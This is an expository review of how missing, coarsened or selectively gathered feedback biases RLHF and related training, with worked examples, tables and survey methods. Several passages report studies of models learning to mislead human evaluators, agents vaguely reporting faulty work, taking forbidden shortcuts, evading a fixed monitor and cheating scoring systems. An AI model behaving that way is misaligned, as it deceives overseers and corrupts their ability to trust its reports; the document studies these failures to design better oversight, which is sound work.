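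The work is theoretical. Its only experiments use the two installation examples with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the researchers set. Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. In one of those three, ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

People are also unlikely to assign probabilities to entire histories. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe beliefs about *features*, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. The value of a history is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator applies the same weights to the features they believe are present. This approach also covers people who see everything but cannot assess it, such as a reader who cannot tell whether a proof is correct.

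Suppose an evaluator values one program at 10 points, believing that it works and is secure, and another at 8, believing that it works and is half as secure. Then security must be worth 4 points and working must be worth 6. So a program that works but is secretly insecure is worth 6 points, even if the evaluator has never knowingly seen one. If the evaluator had believed every working program to be fully secure, we could have learned only that working and security are worth 10 points together.

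Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough for weighted combinations of them to reproduce every combination of features that can occur. The developer still needs a model of those beliefs. Lang and Forré propose, but have not tested, building one from a large AI model's internal representations. These would not have to use the evaluator's features, as long as a linear formula could translate between the two.

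### Coarsened data

Statisticians have a general theory of values known only roughly. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, treat each observation as a set that contains the true value. A rounded number, for instance, stands for a range. Nielsen gives the example of smokers, some of whom report how many cigarettes they smoke and others how many packs. Missing data are the extreme case, in which the set contains every possible value. If an answer is unrated, for example, we know only that the judgement is either approval or disapproval.

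Data are *coarsened at random* if the chance of observing a particular set is the same whichever of its values is the true one. This condition generalises MAR. When it holds, the coarsening process is ignorable under the same conditions as the labelling process is when labels are MAR.

Suppose that of 300 installations, 100 are clean, 100 are faulty and 100 fail. The agent reports every failure, but for 10 clean installations and 60 faulty ones it says only "installed", which could mean either. The analyst sees 90 clean, 40 faulty, 100 failed and 70 "installed". An analyst who assumes coarsening at random would divide the 70 in the ratio 90 to 40 and estimate 138 clean installations instead of 100.

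RLHF makes this problem harder in two ways. The log records the evaluator's choice but not the beliefs they used to weigh the possible outcomes. Training can also change which outcomes the evaluator can tell apart, because an agent that scores higher by being vague about faulty installations will learn to be vague about more of them.

### Giving evaluators a better view

Developers can show evaluators more of the outcome instead of modelling what evaluators fail to see. The dispute over one widely cited experiment supports this approach. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. After the models were trained with a reward model built for the question task, human evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, up from 42.9%. On programming, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

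Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the possible answers and the argument, not the story. The model being trained received an extract too short to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. When they supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

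They also removed the restored text while keeping their other changes. Accuracy then stayed near chance, so including the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy still did not fall as reward rose, so something else in the new set-up had removed that pattern. They tested only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Their criticism weakens the original paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but a reward model that scores answers about a story missing from its input is an example of the problem Lang and colleagues describe.

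Evaluators can also wait for consequences before judging. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants with preferences from a simulated customer. In one version, the customer judged the conversation immediately, and in the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. Then 200 people used the assistants in ten shopping scenarios. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

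| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could not distinguish the two assistants, although one led many people to buy products they did not want. The method is promising when outcomes can be checked or simulated quickly. However, it was tested on only ten scenarios from one kind of shop, which is weak evidence about advice whose effects take years to appear.

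A second model can read the whole record of a tool-using agent's actions. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents forbidden shortcuts in two tasks, answering questions by searching (SearchQA) and shopping online (WebShop). One group learned from final outcomes alone, while others also faced a penalty when a monitor reported a violation. In the researchers' own method, the monitor trains alongside the agent and must cite evidence from the record for a separate verifier to check. The table shows how often two sizes of the Qwen3 model succeeded without using a shortcut.

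| Training | SearchQA, 4B | SearchQA, 8B | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outcomes only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Outcomes and a fixed monitor | 0.1% | 35.1% | 15.6% | 76.6% |
| Outcomes and a monitor that keeps learning | 46.8% | 47.4% | 79.7% | 85.9% |

When trained on outcomes alone, the agents took the shortcut on nearly every SearchQA question. A fixed monitor often failed even though it could read everything, and Li and colleagues found that agents learned to evade it. A fuller view therefore helps only if the monitor can interpret it. The shortcuts were also easy to define and left a trace in the record, which will not be true of every kind of deception.

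Sometimes even the full record of an agent's actions is not enough to tell whether it cheated. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's record and the official result for 40 runs, and asked whether the agent had cheated the scoring system. The model was right 36.4% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. It lacked the scoring program's records, which show whether an attempted trick affected the result. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) cites an earlier study in which an AI judge detected such cheating very well in coding tasks, and limits its concern to open-ended tasks whose success depends on facts outside the transcript.

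Full inspection takes a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full inspections with many quick, partial ones. If the developer chooses the fully inspected cases at random, the residual correction described earlier applies, with the quick judgement in place of the AI judge's verdict. In the CUDA example, the developer would find that quick judgements of the agent that hides errors are 1.5 points too high on average, and subtracting this from 4.5 gives the true figure of 3.0. For the agent that logs its errors, the correction would be zero. Because the correction depends on the policy, the developer needs new inspections whenever training changes it.

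## Repeated training and the choice of what to label next

A developer who retrains a chatbot on its users' labels creates a feedback loop. The current model writes the answers, users label some of them, and the labels shape the next model, which writes the next answers. Errors from missing labels can therefore build up over several rounds.

In the example of blunt and flattering answers, uneven ratings gave flattering answers a false lead of log 2.5 points, and training with β = 1 raised their share from 50% to 71%. Suppose the developer collects new ratings and trains again while users' habits stay the same. If the penalty still keeps the policy close to the original model, the share stays at 71%. If the penalty keeps it close to the latest model instead, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.5, and the share rises to 86%, 94% and then 98%.

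### How sampling changes the policy

The loop also changes which responses people compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the consequences for identity preference optimization (IPO), the method that DIPO corrects for biased AI labels. Let w(a) be the chance that people prefer response a to a response drawn at random from those sampled for comparison. The best policy under IPO is

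π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(w(a)/β) / Z.

This is the formula for RLHF with the win rate w in place of the reward r. A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so sampling different responses changes the policy even if the developer has unlimited labels.

Suppose 55% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 95% prefer b to c. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, a has an average win rate of 55% and b has 63% (counting a response against itself as a draw). The policy then favours b, although most people prefer a to either alternative. If the developer instead samples a and b 45% of the time each and c 10% of the time, a leads by 53% to 52%. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution puts the majority's favourite first for every set of preferences. For any given set that has such a favourite, some distribution puts it first,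 but finding that distribution requires knowing the preferences the labels are meant to measure. They leave that problem to future work.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, sampling doesn't change the order of the responses, but it still affects how strongly the policy favours the best ones. Suppose there are two good responses whose scores differ by one point, and a bad one that nearly always loses to both. If 80% of the sampled responses are bad, the win rates of the two good ones differ by only about 5 percentage points, because both win most of their comparisons. If 10% are bad, the difference is 21 points. With β = 0.1, the policy produces the better response 1.6 times as often as the other good one in the first case, and eight times as often in the second. A model that stops producing bad responses can therefore become less varied, even though people's preferences have not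 changed.

### What happens over many rounds

Chen and colleagues use two settings to describe repeated training. A penalty keeps the new policy near a reference policy, and the first setting, α, is how closely that reference follows the latest model. It is 0 if the reference never changes and 1 if the reference is always the latest model. The second setting, λ, is the share of sampled responses that come from the latest model instead of a fixed source.

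Circular preferences can stop the policy from settling. In the earlier example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. If the current policy favours a, more comparisons include a, which usually loses to c, so the next policies shift towards c. They then shift towards b, which usually beats c, and then back to a. If the reference is fixed and every response is sampled from the latest model, Chen and colleagues' conditions imply that the policy always settles when β is above about 0.14. Below about 0.10, it keeps cycling unless it starts at an exactly even split. Setting α to 0.9 raises the lower threshold to 0.22, and with α = 1 no penalty is strong enough to prevent cycling.

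When preferences are consistent, repeated training can collapse the policy onto one response. With α = 1, the top response eventually takes all the probability because each round adds to its advantage. With α below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but less as α or λ rises or β falls. If λ is zero, repeated training ends at the policy that a single round would give with a penalty of β(1 − α), so setting α to 0.9 has the same long-run effect as making the penalty ten times weaker. Sampling from the latest model concentrates the policy further because good responses are increasingly compared with each other.

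Chen and colleagues ran their equations, without training a language model, on preferences built from HelpSteer, where each prompt has several rated responses. They found 118 sets of four responses with circular preferences and 4,924 with consistent ones. Larger values of α or of λ/β produced stronger cycles in the first group and less varied policies in the second. Some of the circular preferences may come from how the dataset was built. Each pair was compared on a randomly chosen quality, so one pair might be judged on helpfulness and another on length. The results also combine λ and β into a single ratio, so they cannot separate the effect of sampling from the latest model from that of a weaker penalty.

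### A model that sees only what it accepts

The loop is more severe when a model's scores determine which cases get labelled. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* illustrates this with a lender that uses a single feature, x, which is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. Every applicant would repay. The lender predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where θ ranges from 0 to a limit B, and accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

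If the lender could see whether every applicant would repay, it would choose θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and accepts them all. This crude model can do no better, because raising its prediction for one group lowers it for the other. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1, who all repay. The average loss on them is log(1 + exp(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If B is 5, the model gives the accepted group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected group 0.7%. Its average loss is 0.007 on accepted applicants but 4.5 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. The error comes entirely from the missing labels, because the applicants never changed.

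The paper proposes a more cautious way to retrain. The lender sets the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each rejected applicant, and trains on a smooth version of the larger of the two resulting losses. In the example, even a range from 0% to 100% brings θ down to about 0.1, with predictions of 53% and 47%. But the lender still rejects the same 90% of applicants and learns nothing about them.

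In a lending simulation based on American credit scores, the researchers narrowed these ranges by assuming that the chance of repayment changes only gradually between similar applicants. After 400 rounds, the cautious method's model was closer than any competitor's to the one the lender would have reached if it had seen every applicant's outcome. Including accepted applicants from earlier rounds in the training data barely improved on ordinary retraining. A doubly robust method failed completely. It used the model's predictions as acceptance probabilities, although the true probability of acceptance was zero for everyone below the threshold.

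The lender cannot learn from accepted applicants how quickly the chance of repayment changes among rejected ones, so the researchers also tried estimating an upper limit on this rate from applicants accepted at random. The true limit was 0.15, and the estimates averaged 0.46 with 200 random acceptances and 0.21 with 10,000.

### Apple tasting and the need to explore

Machine learning researchers have long studied the need for such experiments. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, study a learner that accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on those it accepts, just as a person must taste an apple to find out whether it is good. A learner that wrongly rejects one kind of apple will never discover the mistake unless it sometimes tastes an apple it expects to be bad. One of the 1992 paper's algorithms, STAP, therefore tastes a random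 sample of the apples it would otherwise reject, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains.

In the lending example, suppose the lender accepts a random 1% of applicants with x = −1. Out of 1,000 applicants, 900 are in that group, so the lender sees outcomes for about nine of them, and all nine repay. Weighted by 100, they represent the whole group, and retraining brings θ back to zero.

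*Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents the first widely applicable learner for this problem that explores without making random choices. If one of the rules the learner considers is always right, the number of mistakes over T items grows no faster than √(T log T), so the error rate falls towards zero. But a learner without random choices gives every item a labelling probability of 0 or 1, so nobody can reweight its labels afterwards. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) also lets the learner choose which item to consider next, which is closer to the situation of a developer choosing from a pool of generated answers.

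A chatbot developer risks less by exploring than a lender does, since a lender may lose money on each random loan. If a safety filter withholds an answer, the developer can send it to an annotator without showing it to the user.

### Labelling at random with known probabilities

A developer can keep missing labels from causing bias by choosing at random which outputs annotators will judge. The probability of being chosen can differ between outputs, and can even depend on earlier labels, as long as the developer logs each probability and the information used to set it. The labels are then missing at random, and if every probability is above zero, the developer can weight each label by the inverse of its logged probability without having to estimate it. This guarantee fails if annotators can skip outputs they dislike.

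A rule that always labels the outputs with the highest score on some recorded measure leaves the same gap in overlap as the lender's threshold. The resulting labels may train the model efficiently if it is right, but they won't reveal its errors about outputs that the rule never selects.

Giving every output the same chance of being labelled is rarely the best use of a limited budget. Three recent papers propose ways to choose more informative labels, and they differ in how easily a developer could correct the results later.

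### Choosing which pairs to compare

Generating responses is cheap and labelling them is expensive, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, suggest generating many responses to each prompt and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Their objective is the quality of the policy that DPO produces from those labels, measured by its expected reward minus the usual penalty. They prove upper and lower bounds which show that, if the model is correct and there are enough labels, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is of the order of

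Tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n.

Here n is the number of labels, I measures how much each of the model's parameters affects the policy, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each parameter. The expression resembles the one Ge and colleagues derived for prediction, except that the developer can now choose Σ.

Suppose one parameter concerns coding and another travel, and their effects on the policy are 0.9 and 0.1. If the developer splits the labels equally between the topics, the trace is 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 2. Splitting them 90 to 10 also gives 2. The best split is 75 to 25, which gives 1.6, so the developer needs 20% fewer labels than with either of the other splits for the same accuracy.

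The exact values of I and Σ depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate them for the starting policy. They prove that this loses little if the two policies are close. To estimate how informative a pair is, they take the difference between the language model's internal summaries of the two responses, which is small for near-duplicates. The Frank–Wolfe optimisation method then finds a weight for each pair by repeatedly moving weight towards the pair that would reduce the trace fastest. The developer draws pairs at random according to these weights.

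In simulations, this method did almost as well as one that knew the best policy. A method that chose responses in proportion to their probability under the starting policy did poorly, and that is roughly how responses are chosen when a developer labels ordinary output. In a test with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the new method's average shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an existing method for choosing comparisons, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another existing method.

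Han and colleagues also trained language models. For film reviews, they chose 175 of 1,000 pairs, and a policy trained on these earned more reward for a given distance from the starting policy than one trained on the first 175 pairs. They then chose half or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogue. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, models trained on these pairs beat the collection's preferred responses more often than models trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the list. Both experiments compared the method only with an arbitrary selection, so they do not show whether it would beat other active methods on language models.

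Drawing pairs at random makes later correction possible. Han and colleagues drew pairs without replacement in the language-model tests, so a pair's chance of selection is not proportional to its weight, but a developer can estimate it by simulating the draw many times. A more serious problem is that the best weights may be zero for some pairs. The developer could avoid this by using a tenth of the labels on pairs drawn with equal probability from the whole pool. With 80,400 labels and 160,800 pairs, every pair would then have at least a 5% chance of being selected.

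### Choosing which rewards to observe

Many AI systems take a sequence of actions, and a developer may have records of those actions but no judgement of whether they were good. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ask which situations in such a record a developer should label with rewards. They aim to maximise the average total reward of the policy that reinforcement learning produces from the partly labelled record. They set every missing reward to zero, much as some methods count a user's silence as dislike.

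They compared several rules for choosing which situations to label, using small games. Visitation sampling draws situations in proportion to how often they occur in the record. Uniform sampling gives every distinct situation the same chance. Guided sampling starts like visitation sampling but increasingly favours situations that lead directly to the one that currently looks most valuable. The table gives the average total reward after labelling half of the situations, with the best possible selection for comparison.

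| Game | Visitation | Guided | Uniform | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 15.4 | 16.1 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −165.9 | −132.7 | −1,235.8 | −75.1 |
| TwoRooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

No rule for choosing what to label next was always best. In TwoRooms, success depends on a narrow passage that rarely appears in the record, so uniform sampling is more likely to label it, but in CliffWalk, uniform sampling did very badly.

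The researchers also found that the best selections included situations along the most rewarding path, situations from which the system could return to that path, and traps. Traps needed labels early, probably because a missing reward counts as zero, which makes an unlabelled trap look harmless. A chatbot developer who ignores unlabelled answers avoids this mistake, but would still have reason to label rare and harmful answers early.

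A greedy rule came close to the best selection by repeatedly adding the situation that most improved the trained policy. Choosing 25 situations out of 50 this way requires training and testing fewer than 1,250 policies, whereas checking every possible selection would require about 126 trillion. But someone has to measure each policy's true performance, and the developer lacks that kind of feedback.

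Visitation, uniform and guided sampling all draw at random, so a developer could record the probabilities and use them for correction, although Chaudhari and colleagues did not use them this way. Guided sampling changes its probabilities as rewards arrive, but the developer knows them at each step. The greedy rule involves no randomness, so it does not allow this correction.

### Labelling where the reward model is uncertain

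Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, later studied a case closer to RLHF, in which the developer keeps the rewards and fits a reward model to them. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) proves a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the limit depends only on the recorded actions, which labelling cannot change. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the situations the best policy would visit. Labels are therefore most useful in situations that a good policy is likely to reach and the reward model is uncertain about.

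Nobody knows where the best policy would go, so their method, SURE, uses the current policy as a guide. It gives each unlabelled situation the score

reach · u² / (1 + u²),

where u is the reward model's uncertainty, between 0 and 1. Reach is high if the current policy tends to go from that situation to ones that look valuable, or if the situation is common in the record. A situation with u = 1 and a reach of 1% scores 0.005, more than one with u = 0.2 and a reach of 5%, which scores 0.002.

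In the main experiments, SURE begins with 64 labels chosen uniformly at random. It fits a reward model designed to underestimate rewards where it is uncertain, trains a policy, and labels the 64 situations with the highest scores. It then repeats these steps until the budget runs out. The table shows the percentage of situations that had to be labelled for the policy to reach 95% of the performance it would have had with all of them labelled.

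| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reach only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

These large savings persisted in further tests on the medium maze and the robot with two other training algorithms. However, the simulator supplied the rewards, so the tests did not include raters who were inconsistent or refused to answer. The uncertainty measure also depends on the reward model having the right form. If a chatbot's reward model cannot represent what makes flattery misleading, the measured uncertainty about flattering answers may be low, and SURE would then seldom select them for labelling.

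SURE records no labelling probabilities that would help to find this error, because after the first 64 labels it labels every situation whose score is high enough and no others. A developer could reserve a few labels in every round for situations drawn at random from the whole pool, and keep those labels out of training. They would give an unbiased estimate of the reward model's average error, but the model would learn slightly more slowly.

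### Following up silent users

Annotators can replace users only when they can tell what users would think. To learn what silent users thought, the developer has to ask some of them. For postal surveys, Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, an excerpt from their 1946 article, recommend posting the questionnaires and then interviewing a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Because the sample is random, the interviews represent everyone who didn't reply.

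In the running example, suppose the developer picks 100 of the 956 silent users at random, asks whether they were satisfied, and gets an answer from all of them. About 72 will say yes. The estimated approval rate is then

1.4% + 95.6% × 72% = 70%,

which is the true rate. The standard error is about 4 percentage points. The calculation needs no assumption about why users stayed silent, because the developer chose at random which of them to ask. Each follow-up answer gets a weight of 9.56 and each original rating a weight of 1, and the developer can use the same weights to train a reward model.

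Even a follow-up with 25 answers helps, because its standard error would be about 9 points, while the raw approval rate of 32% is wrong by 38 points. Precision depends mainly on how many people answer, not on their share of all users. A service with a million silent users could ask 1,000 of them and get a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The result is less certain if some people ignore the follow-up. Suppose 80 of the 100 answer and 58 of them say yes. Between 58 and 78 of the 100 were satisfied, so the overall approval rate is between 57% and 76%, before allowing for sampling error. This worst-case interval is 19 points wide, compared with almost 96 points without the follow-up. Persuading the 20 who didn't answer to do so would narrow it, but asking another 100 people would leave it about as wide if 20 of them also ignored the question.

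Following up with people or firms that haven't responded can be expensive. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel's *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* describes business surveys in which each further attempt to reach a large firm generally costs more than the last. Smaller firms get cheaper reminders without personal contact, and in effect choose whether to take part. The article suggests limiting further contact to a random sample of the firms that have not replied. NORC, an American survey research organisation, describes a similar design in the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau first contacts households by post and telephone, then selects a sample of those that still haven't responded, which helps to control the cost.

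For a chatbot, the main drawback of asking for feedback is that it interrupts users. A brief question to a few randomly chosen users would disturb far fewer people than a pop-up after every answer, and with so few people to contact, the developer could also send them a reminder. The developer does need to repeat the follow-up when the model changes.

Asking users a question can also change their response. Some dissatisfied users may say yes to be polite. If 10% of the dissatisfied silent users did so, the estimate would rise from 70% to 73%. Other users may have had no opinion until the question appeared, or may have found a mistake in the model's answer since reading it. A late question can therefore measure something different from an immediate thumbs-up, and may be the better measure if the developer cares whether the answer was useful in the end.

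The developer can test for some of these effects by randomly varying the wording and timing. Asking the same question of a random sample of users who have already pressed a button would show how often the two responses differ. If a fifth of those who gave a thumbs-down now say they were satisfied, the developer should not combine the two kinds of response as if they measured the same judgement.
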